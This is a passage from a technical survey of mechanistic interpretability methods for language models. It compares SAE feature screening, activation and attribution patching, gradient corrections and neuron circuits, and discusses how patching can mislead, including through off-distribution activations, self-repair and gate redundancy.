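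Comparing SAEs on the same model gives better evidence that the dictionary matters. On Gemma-3-1B, single-word features from GemmaScope had a significant effect in 9 of 26 layers, while those from another type of SAE had one in 18 of 25. A null result for the "coffee" feature in one dictionary may therefore not hold for the "coffee" feature in another.

Later layers can also compensate for a removed component, and an SAE's selection of features makes effects harder to trace through the network. A TopK SAE keeps only the strongest features, so a small change can push one out and let another in. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) reports that zeroing one feature changed which features a later SAE selected in 74 to 89% of cases, across five public pairs of TopK SAEs. In those cases, newly selected features accounted for 33 to 39% of the squared change in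 feature strengths. Tracking only the features that were active beforehand would miss that part of the effect. The problem was much smaller for a pair of ReLU SAEs, where features switching on or off accounted for only 5% of the change.

None of the language-model experiments establishes that a particular feature is unused. That would require ablating it both alone and with likely substitutes, on varied prompts, and finding no change anywhere in the output distribution. Bal's toy network comes closer to separating the possible reasons for a null result, because the concepts are known and Bal recorded both whether each feature was active and what ablating and steering it did. But Bal presented only one concept at a time and didn't examine how features interact.

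### How well activity works as a screen

A screen can make two kinds of mistake. A false alarm is a selected feature that lacks the predicted effect, and a missed feature has the effect but wasn't selected. Most of these studies give some indication of how often predictions fail, but they chose features in different ways:

| Study | How features were chosen | Predicted effect | Share without it |
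|---|---|---|---|
| Gur-Arieh and colleagues | At random, then described from activating texts | Judge matches steered text to the description | 51% (guessing would give 67%) |
| Arad and colleagues | At random | Output score of at least 0.01 | About 60% |
| Cho and colleagues | By decoder direction | Word's logit changes by more than 0.1 | 42% for numbers, 87% for content nouns |
| Bal, well-trained SAE | By decoder direction | Ablation changes the matched concept | 9% |
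| Hoang and colleagues | By activity on at least 90% of prompts | Removing the set harms the task more than random sets do | 0 of 12 sets |

Only Hoang and colleagues screened features by their activity on a task, and they report the damage for whole sets, not for each feature, so the false-alarm rate for individual features chosen this way is still unknown. The 60% from Arad and colleagues is a useful baseline for a steering screen to beat, since it is roughly how often a random feature falls short of an output score of 0.01.

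Zero-ablating a feature that is off at every token of a prompt changes nothing. Researchers can therefore discard features that are never active on the test prompts without missing anything that zero-ablating single features would find on those prompts. They introduce mistakes when they rank the remaining features by how well their activity tracks the behaviour, or when they look at only one token position. Guo and colleagues probed only the last token, so they missed features that matter only earlier in the prompt.

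Hoang and colleagues' strict activity rule also seems to have missed some features. Their random control sets contained only features that had failed the rule, yet removing these features still lowered accuracy by an average of 1.3 to 7.9 percentage points, depending on the task and SAE. Measuring the miss rate properly would require ablating a random sample of the active features that the rule rejected.

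Inactivity is a less reliable reason to discard a feature for steering. Bal steered opposite concepts through features that were never active for those concepts. A feature can also appear inactive because the dataset lacks input that activates it. Gur-Arieh and colleagues wrote prompts for 1,850 Gemma-2-2B features that a public database listed as never active, basing the prompts on the tokens each feature promotes. These prompts activated 62% of the residual-stream features and 9% of the MLP features. Most of the successful prompts were a start-of-text marker followed by one token, so many of these features may rarely matter in ordinary text.

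The best way to choose features therefore depends on the intervention. For ablation, the features that are active on the task make a sensible shortlist, as long as it covers every token position. For steering, the tokens that a feature promotes are a better guide than the texts that activate it, and researchers can check each candidate with Arad and colleagues' output score, which requires a single altered forward pass.

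## Measured costs, and gradient estimates as a cheaper form of patching

Activation patching requires one altered forward pass per candidate, which is practical when screening has narrowed the candidates to twenty features. Testing every component of a model this way takes far more work, so researchers often estimate patching effects from gradients instead. How much work this saves depends on the number of components and on computing resources that a count of forward passes doesn't include.

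### Counting passes for one task

GPT-2 Small has 144 attention heads. Patching each head separately on 100 indirect object identification (IOI) prompts, each paired with a contrast prompt, takes a clean run, a contrast run and 144 patched runs per pair, or 14,600 forward passes in all. Attribution patching takes two forward passes and one backward pass per pair, however many heads there are. A backward pass takes roughly twice as much computation as a forward pass.

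Reading dictionary features takes one forward pass per prompt, plus the encoder of the sparse autoencoder (SAE). GPT-2 Small has 124 million parameters and does roughly one multiplication per parameter for each token. An encoder with 98,304 features does 768 multiplications per feature, one for each activation entry. This adds 75 million multiplications per token, or about 60% of a forward pass.

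| Method | Forward passes | Backward passes | Total, in forward passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patching every head | 14,600 | 0 | 14,600 |
| Attribution patching | 200 | 100 | about 400 |
| Reading features at one layer | 100 | 0 | about 160, with the encoder |

Reading all 12 layers with dictionaries this large would take the equivalent of about 830 forward passes, twice the compute of attribution patching. Patching also takes somewhat less compute than the table shows, because a patched run only recomputes the layers after the patched head, which saves about half the work on average.

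The difference in passes is larger for connections between components. An attention head has three inputs (query, key and value) that determine where it attends and what it copies. If each input counts separately, GPT-2 Small has 32,491 connections, and patching them all on 100 pairs takes 3.2 million forward passes. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (Sun, 2025) counts over 79,000 connections in Gemma-2-2B. Attribution patching still needs only three passes per pair.

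Dictionary features are numerous too, but patching a feature does nothing if it is inactive in both runs. Suppose 50 features are active per token in each run and the prompt has 15 tokens. Then at most 1,500 patches per prompt pair can have an effect at one layer, or 150,000 for 100 pairs.

### Measured run times

Ferrando and Voita report that information flow routes took 5 seconds and ACDC took 8 minutes, about 100 times as long. O'Neill and Bui report that counting SAE codes took under 15 seconds. The methods produce different outputs, since ACDC prunes individual connections while the code-counting method ranks 144 heads.

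*Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) gives more detailed timings. On one GPU, patching each of the 14,336 neurons in an MLP layer of Gemma-2-9B took an average of 125 seconds per layer for an IOI prompt and 53 seconds for a factual one. Attribution patching took about 0.3 seconds for either.

The speed-up was therefore between 190 and 430 times, although exact patching needs several thousand times as many passes. The gap in time is smaller than the gap in passes because GPUs can process many patched runs together. Even so, at 125 seconds per layer per prompt, patching every neuron in all 42 layers on 100 prompts would take about six days.

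### Training, labels and contrast prompts

Pass counts and run times leave out the time needed to train the dictionary. In *Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)*, Leask, Nanda and Al Moubayed (2025) put the training time for GPT-2 Small at two to eight hours per SAE, for dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 features. For larger models, the dictionary can have more parameters than the model itself. Leask et al. note that the largest public SAEs for Gemma-2-2B have almost 5 billion, compared with the model's 2 billion.

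Whether training pays off depends on what the dictionary replaces. Suppose a GPU runs 1,000 forward passes per second on short prompts, a backward pass takes as long as two of them, reading features takes no time, and the readings answer the same question as the patches. The number of analyses needed to repay the training time is then:

| Analysis replaced (100 prompt pairs) | Time per analysis | To repay 2 hours | To repay 8 hours |
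|---|---|---|---|
| Patching 144 heads | 15 seconds | 490 | 1,970 |
| Patching 32,491 connections | 54 minutes | 3 | 9 |
| Attribution patching | 0.4 seconds | 18,000 | 72,000 |

Training a dictionary could soon save more compute than it uses if the dictionary replaced exhaustive patching of connections, but hardly ever if it replaced attribution patching. These figures are for one SAE at one layer, and covering all 12 layers would multiply them by 12. A researcher who downloads a public dictionary, however, spends no compute on training. The last assumption favours dictionaries the most, since activations alone often fail to predict the result of a patch.

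Features also need labels, which can mean one language-model call for each of 98,304 features, plus the work of checking the labels. Researchers can reduce this by labelling only the features that appear in a circuit.

Patching and attribution patching both require someone to write contrast prompts. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) try to do without them in *Beyond Patching*. For each task, they take 100 prompts with five paraphrases of each and calculate the gradient of the model's loss with respect to each head's weights. They average these gradients over the paraphrases, find the directions that recur across prompts within a layer, and rank heads by their share of those directions and by how consistent the layer's gradients are.

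On six tasks in GPT-2 Small, this ranking did about as well as attribution patching or better. Its top ten heads for IOI all belonged to the known 26-head circuit, as did the top ten from the integrated-gradients version of attribution patching. The method takes 500 forward and 500 backward passes, nearly four times as much computation as attribution patching on 100 pairs, so it saves human work but not computer time. Users must still supply paraphrases and an output measure such as the logit difference, and testing the ranking still required contrast prompts.

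### How attribution patching works

Attribution patching estimates a patch by its first-order effect, the change in the activation times the slope of the output at its current value:

$$\hat{\Delta} = (\mathbf{a}_{\text{contrast}} - \mathbf{a}_{\text{clean}})^\top\, \nabla_{\mathbf{a}} L$$

L is the output measure on the clean prompt, such as the logit difference. One backward pass gives the slope of L with respect to every activation in the network, so the number of components hardly affects the compute required.

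Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, applied gradient estimates to connections between components. Exact patching of every connection in GPT-2 Small would have taken too much compute, so they compared the estimates with exact patching on the smaller Docstring model. The estimates matched the true effects poorly, explaining 27% of the variance (R² = 0.27), and were typically about twice as large.

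Attribution patching nevertheless recovered known circuits better than ACDC on two of three tasks. Finding a circuit mostly requires ranking important connections above unimportant ones, which an estimate can do even if the effect sizes it gives are wrong. This also helps explain why gradient methods do so well on MIB. Running ACDC on the connections kept by attribution patching further improved the results.

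The estimate fails when the slope at the starting point differs from the slope over the rest of the change. Suppose a head divides its attention between two tokens, and "Mary" scores 6 points higher than "John", so the softmax gives "Mary" 99.8% of the attention. If a patch lowers the gap by 8 points, to −2, the attention on "Mary" falls to 12%, a change of −0.88. But the softmax is saturated at 99.8%, where its slope is only 0.0025 per point, so attribution patching predicts a change of −0.02.

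Curvature can also cause overestimates. If the scores start equal, "Mary" gets half the attention and the slope is 0.25 per point. Raising the gap by 6 points adds 0.50 to the attention weight, but the gradient estimate is 6 × 0.25 = 1.5, which would put the weight at 2, above its maximum of 1.

A poor choice of output measure can make every gradient estimate zero. Some researchers measure the KL divergence between the patched and original output probabilities, which is zero without a patch and positive otherwise. The unpatched run is therefore at a minimum, where the gradient is zero. Syed and colleagues avoided this by using task-specific measures such as the logit difference.

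### Integrated gradients and relevance patching

Averaging slopes at several points between the original and patched activations, as integrated gradients does, corrects most of the error from saturation. In the softmax example, ten equally spaced points give −0.91, close to the true effect of −0.88. The estimate converges to the exact effect of patching that component as the number of points increases.

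This accuracy takes more computation. One backward pass can serve many components if they don't affect each other, but components at different depths need separate calculations. In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) estimate that treating each head separately with ten steps takes about 25 GPU-days per task for a model with 8 billion parameters.

*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) kept the single backward pass but changed what it calculates. Its method, relevance patching (RelP), treats certain nonlinear factors as constants during that pass, including the scaling in layer norm and the gate that determines how much of a neuron's input gets through. He and colleagues froze the same kind of gate to trace features through an MLP.

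Freezing the gate can help when the gradient is close to zero. A neuron with the GELU function multiplies its input z by a gate, the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. At an input of −0.75, the gate is 0.23 but the slope of the function is almost exactly zero. If a patch raises the input to 2, the output rises by 2.12. The gradient estimate of this change is almost zero, while the frozen-gate estimate is 0.23 × 2.75, or 0.62, which is too small but has the right sign.

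Rezaei Jafari and colleagues measured how well both estimates correlated with exact patching on 100 IOI prompts. In each cell, the first number is for attribution patching and the second for RelP:

| Model | MLP outputs | Attention outputs | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.195 / 0.992 | 0.979 / 0.962 | 0.753 / 0.968 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.006 / 0.956 | 0.461 / 0.965 | 0.740 / 0.853 |
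| Gemma-2-2B | 0.910 / 0.952 | 0.942 / 0.956 | 0.391 / 0.769 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.471 / 0.622 | 0.395 / 0.569 | 0.230 / 0.549 |

The improvement from 0.006 to 0.956 is the largest in the study and isn't representative of the rest. For attention outputs in GPT-2 Small, attribution patching was already slightly better than RelP. On Qwen2-7B, the largest model, RelP's correlations were only 0.55 to 0.62, so even its best result explained less than 40% of the variance. Correlations also depend heavily on a few extreme values. In GPT-2 Small, the first MLP layer acts almost as part of the token embedding, and linear estimates are known to be unreliable there, which may be much of the reason the correlation was only 0.195.

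RelP also needs rules suited to the model's design. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues used no special rule for attention, so RelP would not correct the saturated softmax in the example above.

### Second-order corrections

Zhang and Wang's correction, from June 2026, takes account of how the slope itself changes. If **δ** is the change in the activation and H is the matrix of second derivatives (the Hessian), the corrected estimate is

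$$\hat{\Delta}_2 = \hat{\Delta} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\boldsymbol{\delta}^\top H\, \boldsymbol{\delta}$$

The Hessian covers everything between the patched component and the output. Earlier corrections used only the curvature of the component's own activation function, but Zhang and Wang found that this had almost no correlation with the curvature of the whole network (r = 0.04), which was 2 to 66 times as large.

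The correction works best when the patch is small. In the softmax example, it moves the estimate from −0.02 only to −0.10, because the curvature at the starting point is nearly as flat as the slope. Zhang and Wang therefore also split the patch into several steps and correct each one. They measured the error on the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects:

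| Model and task | Attribution patching | One corrected step | Five corrected steps | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, IOI | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% | 3.3% |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% | 17.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual recall | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% | 40.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual recall | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% | – |

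On Pythia-410M, a single step overshot and more than doubled the error. On the factual tasks with Gemma-2-2B, integrated gradients and the five-step correction agree almost perfectly, yet both are wrong by about 40%. Since both should approach the exact effect as the number of steps grows, this suggests that most of the remaining error has some cause other than curvature, such as a difference between how the experimenters calculated the estimates and how they performed the patches.

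More basically, correcting a component can take longer than patching it. The second-order term requires a forward pass and two backward passes for each component, while an exact patch requires one forward pass. Zhang and Wang's correction looks fast in their comparison with integrated gradients, which is slower still. They also propose a reliability score for deciding which components to correct, but the score contains the same second-order term, so calculating it for every component requires most of the computation it is meant to save.

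Both of them then worked on the October 2026 study that timed Gemma-2-9B, and its measurements support this objection. In a test on attention heads in Qwen3-8B, one second-order calculation took as long as about 15 exact patches, though the experimenters ran the patches in batches and the calculations one at a time. Their results for MLP neurons on IOI prompts were similar:

| Method | Seconds per layer | Remaining error |
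|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching alone | 0.3 | 1.47% |
| Second-order correction of 256 neurons | 18.7 | 1.32% |
| Exact patches of the neurons with the largest estimates | 2.6 | 1.29% |
| Guided-AP (exact patches plus a shared correction) | 2.7 | 0.95% |
| Exact patches of all 14,336 neurons | 125.2 | 0 |

The error is the sum of the absolute errors divided by the sum of the true absolute effects. It is far lower than in the previous table, partly because the measure is different and partly because patching a single neuron changes much less than patching a whole head.

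Zhang, Zheng and Wang propose Guided-AP, which works because the errors on one prompt often have the same sign. It patches 64 neurons chosen from across the range of estimates and adds their median error to the estimate for every unpatched neuron. It uses another 192 patches on the neurons with the largest estimates. Across three tasks, this left 17 to 26% less error than spending the same time patching only the neurons with the largest estimates.

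Corrections learned on earlier prompts are less dependable. When applied to the average effects of attention heads, they reduced the error by 75 to 79% on factual completion but increased it by 52% on IOI in Qwen2.5-7B. For a researcher with a short list of important components, patching them exactly is simpler and leaves no approximation error.

### Gradients through a dictionary

Gradient estimates are most useful where there are too many components to patch, and dictionaries create exactly that situation. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, combine the two. They add an error term to each SAE reconstruction, much as attribution graphs do for transcoders, and then treat every feature and error term as a component of the model:

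1. They run the model on a prompt and its contrast prompt, such as "The teacher" and "The teachers", and record the feature strengths and error terms.
2. They calculate the gradient of the output with respect to each one.
3. They estimate each patching effect and keep the features and error terms above a threshold.
4. They estimate the effects of connections between those that remain, and apply a second threshold.

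Ordinary attribution patching was accurate for most features but underestimated effects in the first MLP layer and the early residual stream, so integrated gradients with ten steps replaced it.

On subject-verb agreement, about 100 features and error terms accounted for most of Pythia-70M's performance, and about 500 accounted for most of Gemma-2-2B's. With neurons as the units, accounting for half of the performance took about 1,500 in Pythia-70M and 50,000 in Gemma-2-2B. This comparison overstates the advantage of SAE features, because each error term is a whole vector that can contain anything the SAE missed. Removing the error terms in the residual stream severely reduced performance. The test also left out the first third of each circuit, where many components respond to specific words that didn't recur in the test prompts.

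The method doesn't always need contrast prompts. With a single prompt, Marks and colleagues estimate the effect of setting each feature to zero. This let them build thousands of circuits for behaviours found by automatic clustering. They also used the features to edit a classifier that predicted people's professions partly from their gender. A person read the features in its circuit and chose the irrelevant ones to ablate.

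### Whether circuits need a trained dictionary

The large gap between features and neurons was a strong argument for training dictionaries. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that the gap came mostly from which neurons were chosen and how they were scored. They repeated the subject-verb tests on Llama-3.1-8B.

An MLP layer multiplies its input by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies the results by a second matrix. Earlier comparisons treated the entries of the final output as neurons. Arora and colleagues instead used the numbers just before the second matrix. The nonlinear function acts on each of these numbers separately, which favors storing distinct information in each one. The second matrix then mixes them. This change alone made the circuits about 100 times smaller.

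Replacing integrated gradients with RelP closed most of the remaining gap. About 200 neurons then preserved nearly all of the model's performance, and ablating them removed nearly all of it, matching the results with SAE features on MLP outputs. RelP needed one backward pass instead of ten, and nobody had to train or load a dictionary.

They also traced how the instruction-tuned version of the model answers "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" From the 257 highest-scoring neurons, they picked 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, including "Texas" and "say a capital". Steering five of the six groups changed the model's top answer. For example, suppressing the "Texas" group made it name the capital of another state. Across 50 such questions, changing the strength of a single "say a capital" neuron usually made the model answer with the state instead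 of the capital.

This is good evidence that a circuit can be small without a dictionary, but weaker evidence that people can understand it. Arora and colleagues chose the 23 neurons by hand, and some of the neurons' descriptions fit their groups only loosely. One neuron in the "Dallas" group mainly responds to Houston, and one in the "say Austin" group promotes words ending in "un". The connections were also less sparse than the neurons. Keeping more than 80% of the model's performance required about 100,000 connections among the top 1,000 neurons.

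The benchmark tasks are also simple, and choosing between "is" and "are" may involve unusually few neurons. The comparison depends on the SAEs as well. Arora and colleagues used one public collection for Llama and another for Gemma-2, so better SAEs might still outperform neurons.

Other evidence supports the same conclusion, however, including the results for neurons in MIB's second track and in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*. Neurons scored by RelP are now a sensible first choice for finding which parts of an MLP affect an answer. A dictionary is worth the compute needed to train it only if it gives clearer labels or covers the residual stream, where no nonlinear function singles out individual entries.

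### Dictionaries made from recorded activations

Another way to avoid the compute that training requires is to build a dictionary without gradient descent. Leask and colleagues' method, ITDA, uses recorded activations as the dictionary's directions. It approximates each new activation as a sum of a few existing entries, and adds the activation to the dictionary if the error is too large.

It finds the sum by matching pursuit, which repeatedly picks the entry that best matches what is left of the activation and subtracts that entry's contribution. Suppose the dictionary contains (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), and the new activation is (2, 2). The second entry matches best, with a strength of 2.8, and subtracting it leaves (0.32, −0.24). Subtracting 0.32 times the first entry then leaves (0, −0.24). If the squared error, 0.058, is above the threshold, the method scales (2, 2) to length 1 and adds it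 as a third entry.

Building an ITDA dictionary for GPT-2 Small took 8 minutes on average, compared with two to eight hours for an SAE. It needed about a million tokens, while SAEs use hundreds of millions. Under the assumptions of the earlier break-even table, the dictionary would break even after about 33 rounds of patching all 144 heads. The prompt and token that produced each entry serve as its label, but this label can mislead. In Llama-3.1-70B, one entry came from the word "a" but responded to offers of help with homework.

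On two Pythia models, ITDA dictionaries generally preserved the model's predictions better than the original ReLU SAEs but worse than the more modern top-K SAEs. On Gemma-2-2B, they did substantially worse than both. Leask and colleagues do not recommend them for tracing circuits where public SAEs exist. They consider the dictionaries more useful for very large models, and built some for Llama-3.1-405B on a single consumer GPU. This does not include the hardware needed to run Llama and collect its activations, which was so expensive that they did not evaluate the dictionaries on standard benchmarks.

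ITDA also shifts some of the computation from training to use. An SAE compares an activation with its dictionary once. Basic matching pursuit repeats this comparison for every entry it selects, so writing an activation as a sum of 50 entries takes about 50 comparisons with the whole dictionary.

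## Tests of activation patching itself

An activation patch shows exactly how the output changes when one activation takes a particular value on a particular prompt. But researchers usually want to know how the network works when nobody is altering it, and patching can give the wrong answer to that question. Comparisons that test estimates needing less compute against exact patches treat the patch as the true answer, although the estimate is sometimes right when the two disagree.

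### Activations the network would not produce

Patching part of an activation can create a combination that no prompt produces. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) illustrate this with a circle in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. If the natural activations for a class fill a circle of radius 1 around the origin, taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle, 1.41 from its centre. With enough patches, some results fall outside almost any shape except a box aligned with the coordinate axes. Grant and colleagues also measured a shift away from natural activations in three common procedures: adding the average difference between two classes, inserting the reconstructions of a sparse autoencoder (SAE), and distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains directions to make an intervention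 succeed.

The shift is harmless if later layers ignore the direction in which the activation moved. It matters when it switches on a computation that the network never uses on real prompts. Suppose an activation has two coordinates:

- The first is 1 on prompts that call for "he" and −1 on prompts that call for "she", but later layers ignore it.
- The second is 0 on every prompt, but later layers would answer "he" if it were positive.

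The network normally chooses the pronoun using information stored elsewhere. A researcher patches only the diagonal direction (1, 1), copying its value from a "he" prompt at (1, 0) into a "she" prompt at (−1, 0). This moves the activation to (0, 1), and the network answers "he". The researcher concludes that the diagonal stores gender, but the patch changed the answer by activating a dormant pathway. Replacing the whole activation would have given (1, 0) and left the answer unchanged.

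Makelov and others constructed a case like this in a 2023 paper, and other researchers disputed how often it happens in practice. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested it by planting dormant pathways in four language models, from GPT-2 Small to Qwen2.5-7B. Each pathway was active only when its input exceeded that input's highest value across the benchmark prompts, so the models' behaviour on those prompts didn't change. Because Liu and Chen could switch the pathways off, they knew which interventions depended on them.

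When DAS was trained on pronoun prompts with the planted pathways in place, 81 to 100% of its successes relied mainly on those pathways, for three of the four kinds planted. On subject-verb agreement, the share was at most 7% in GPT-2 but up to 76% in Qwen2.5-7B. Checking whether an altered activation was close to natural ones did not help. On the pronoun task, altered activations were typically closer to natural ones in successes that relied on a planted pathway than in genuine successes.

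These results show what DAS does when a dormant pathway is available, but not how often real networks have one, so Liu and Chen also examined unmodified models. They reran each successful intervention with every later MLP neuron limited to its range on natural prompts with the same answer, then measured how much of the decision disappeared. No successful patch of a whole activation depended on out-of-range neurons, and at most 0.8% of successes did for any standard method, including DAS. But when they barred DAS from using the most important directions, about 30% of its successes on subject-verb agreement in Qwen2.5-7B looked suspicious.

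The test caught 80 to 94% of the successes that came through planted pathways when some neurons were outside their normal range, but at most 2.6% when every neuron was within its range and only the combination was unusual. It also covered only MLP neurons at the last token. Within those limits, ordinary patching of whole activations looks fairly safe, but methods that search for a direction to patch deserve much more suspicion. These include DAS, which gets the highest scores on the feature track of the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB).

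Penalising DAS for producing unusual activations in later layers can reduce the problem. When Liu and Chen did this in GPT-2, the share of pronoun successes that relied on planted pathways fell from nearly all to under 5%, while the success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%. The penalty helped much less with the version of DAS barred from the important directions, where at least 92% of the remaining successes still relied on planted pathways.

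### Self-repair

Ablation can also make an important component look unimportant, because later components may compensate for its loss. Researchers call this self-repair, or the "hydra effect", a name that comes from 2023 work on a 7-billion-parameter model. Suppose head A normally adds 3 to the logit difference, and a later head B adds 0.8 times whatever A falls short of 3:

| Run | A adds | B adds | Logit difference |
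|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| A ablated | 0 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| B ablated | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Both ablated | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Head A produces the whole logit difference, but ablating it reduces that difference by only 0.6, and ablating head B alone doesn't reduce it at all. Ablating both destroys the behaviour, so someone who tested each head separately would wrongly conclude that neither mattered much.

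The indirect object identification (IOI) circuit in GPT-2 Small works in a similar way. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed the three main Name Mover Heads, and the logit difference on their prompts fell only from 2.57 to 2.29. The direct contribution of the eight Backup Name Mover Heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Holding the backups at their original outputs reduced the logit difference by a further 0.57, which confirms that the backups were doing some of the repair.

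Path patching is one remedy, because it lets a researcher remove A's direct contribution to the output while B still receives A's original value. In the example, this recovers A's full effect of 3 but doesn't reveal B.

Gong and colleagues look for backups by measuring each head's ablation effect twice, with the main heads present and with them removed, and ranking heads by how much the effect grows. For B, it grows from 0 to 2.4. This ranking recovered the known backups with a ROC AUC of 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best gradient-based score from the intact model. Removing other sets of three heads that did similar damage gave an AUC of only about 0.40, so the result depends on removing the right heads. The method takes about two runs per candidate but requires knowing the main heads first. Without that knowledge, a search in GPT-2 Small would have to test 10,296 pairs of heads, or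 487,344 triples.

They also prove that a completely dormant backup can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant component based only on each component's activation, gradient and individual ablation effect. Real backups may be easier to find. The IOI backups already contributed 0.57 in the intact model, and a ranking based on which heads are active together reached an AUC of 0.93. In a more demanding test, however, removing that ranking's top eight heads along with the Name Movers reproduced the effect of removing the real backups less accurately than removing eight random heads did.

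### What the replacement value does

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that self-repair doesn't involve components switching on at all. In their view, some components constantly push against others, and an ablation releases the pressure. They asked four models whether statements were true or false, and pairs of statements differed only in the claimed fact. If a neuron's value on one statement is a and its value on the opposite statement is a′, they describe any replacement value v as a dose λ:

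$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}, \qquad m = \frac{a + a'}{2}, \qquad \Delta = a' - a$$

A dose of 1 leaves the neuron unchanged, 0 removes the difference between true and false, and −1 is an ordinary patch from the opposite statement. Suppose the neuron's value is 4 on the original statement and 2 on the opposite one. Setting it to zero is a dose of −3, far past the opposite statement. If the values were 4 and −4, the same ablation would be a dose of 0. Setting activations to zero therefore applies a different dose on every prompt, and replacing them with averages has a milder version of the same problem.

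For doses between −1 and 1, the contribution of a later component r was close to a straight line:

$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\lambda$$

A negative slope γ means that the component opposes the neuron. Of 81 components, 52 had reliably negative slopes and 16 had reliably positive ones. Lines fitted at three doses predicted the effects at two intermediate doses with a median error of 9% of each component's range. Compensation that switched on at a threshold would fit less well. This is good evidence for gradual compensation, but it comes from only one task, and Ahmad and colleagues chose the components because their output directions promote or suppress words for truth and falsehood. They also tested the heads of the IOI circuit. Seven of the ten heads they could test followed the same law, and all seven opposed the signal.

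The weights partly predicted the size of the slope. Components that read directions close to the one the neuron writes tended to have steeper slopes, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82 across the four models. A researcher could use this alignment to list likely compensators before ablating anything. However, it doesn't show whether a component opposes or supports the neuron, and it predicts the component's ordinary effect about as well as it predicts the slope.

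Replacing activations with values from a contrast prompt avoids the most extreme changes, but no replacement works best on every task. Conmy and colleagues found that ACDC perfectly recovered the circuits of two small compiled networks when it used zeros, but did poorly on them when it used values from other inputs. On the Docstring task, zeros did far worse than values from other inputs, and the resulting circuit preferred the wrong answer. The circuit ACDC finds also depends on the output measure. When it was set to preserve the logit difference on IOI, it missed the Negative Name Mover Heads, presumably because these heads lower the logit difference, so removing them counts as an improvement. The choice of contrast prompt can also change which heads matter, as with starting years ending in 00 and 01 in the greater-than task.

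### OR gates and the direction of a patch

Redundancy hides causes even when no component compensates for their removal. For example, removing one input of an OR gate changes nothing while the other input is on. Conmy and colleagues built a small transformer with such a gate, and ACDC found only one of the inputs because, once it had removed the first, it had to keep the second.

Patching in the other direction solves this simple case. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) distinguishes OR gates, AND gates and "adders", whose inputs contribute separately. Suppose both inputs are 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the contrast prompt:

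| Gate | Clean output | Clean run, one input set to 0 | Contrast output | Contrast run, one input set to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| AND | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Adder | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Copying contrast values into the clean run finds the inputs of AND gates and adders, while copying clean values into the contrast run finds those of OR gates and adders. Running both finds the inputs of all three, and comparing the results shows which type of gate each input belongs to. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) sorts connections this way and reports that doing so takes little extra computation.

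Patching one component at a time in both directions can still miss components that matter when AND and OR gates combine. Suppose the output is (A OR B) AND C. Setting A to 0 in the clean run changes nothing because B is still on, and setting A to 1 in the contrast run changes nothing because C is still off. Both tests miss B for the same reason. A researcher has to restore A and C together, or remove A and B together, to see that A matters.

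### Whether an effect carries over

Circuit explanations usually combine many measurements of single components. If patching head B changes the logit difference by 0.5, the explanation may depend on B still contributing 0.5 after an earlier head A has changed. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (November 2026) shows why single patches generally can't test this.

Summarise the heads' outputs by two numbers, a and b. Suppose both are 1 on the clean prompt, and that B copies A, so b = a. Patching A to 3 gives (3, 3), because B recomputes. Patching B to 3 gives (1, 3), because A comes earlier and doesn't change. Single patches can only reach the two lines b = a and a = 1. The expression

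$$(a - 1)(b - a)$$

is zero on both lines, so adding any multiple of it to a proposed mechanism leaves all the predictions about single patches unchanged. At (3, 1) the expression is −4, so the proposals disagree there, but reaching that point means setting both heads at once. This is the same difficulty that Guo and colleagues proved for recorded activations.

The problem grows with the number of components. If candidate mechanisms are polynomials of degree up to three and the connections are straight lines, single patches leave 30% of the dimensions of that class untested with two components and 71.4% with five. In 185 runs on GPT-2 Small and two Qwen models, however, the recorded values were scattered around the lines, so single patches provided some evidence about every cubic mechanism, though it was often weak. In 171 of the runs, the interaction predicted from the connection was more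 than ten times as visible, in mean square, when the experimenters patched both components together as it was in single patches.

Their direct test needs four measurements. Let Y(u, v) be the logit difference when A's output is u and B's is v, with 0 meaning that a head keeps its clean output. The change in B's effect is

$$T = \left[Y(u,v) - Y(u,0)\right] - \left[Y(0,v) - Y(0,0)\right]$$

For example, suppose replacing B's output lowers the logit difference from 3.5 to 3.0 when A is clean, and from 2.0 to 1.6 when A has changed. B's effect changes from −0.5 to −0.4, so T is 0.1, or 20% of the original effect.

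They measured T on the IOI circuit, with an S-Inhibition Head as A and a Name Mover Head as B. In the median run, the root-mean-square change in the Name Mover's effect over 256 combinations of replacement outputs was 2.62% of the effect's typical size, or about 0.007 logits. The largest change for any single combination in a run had a median of 17.4%. A preregistered replication on 24 new prompts met both of its criteria for a small change in all eight sentence templates.

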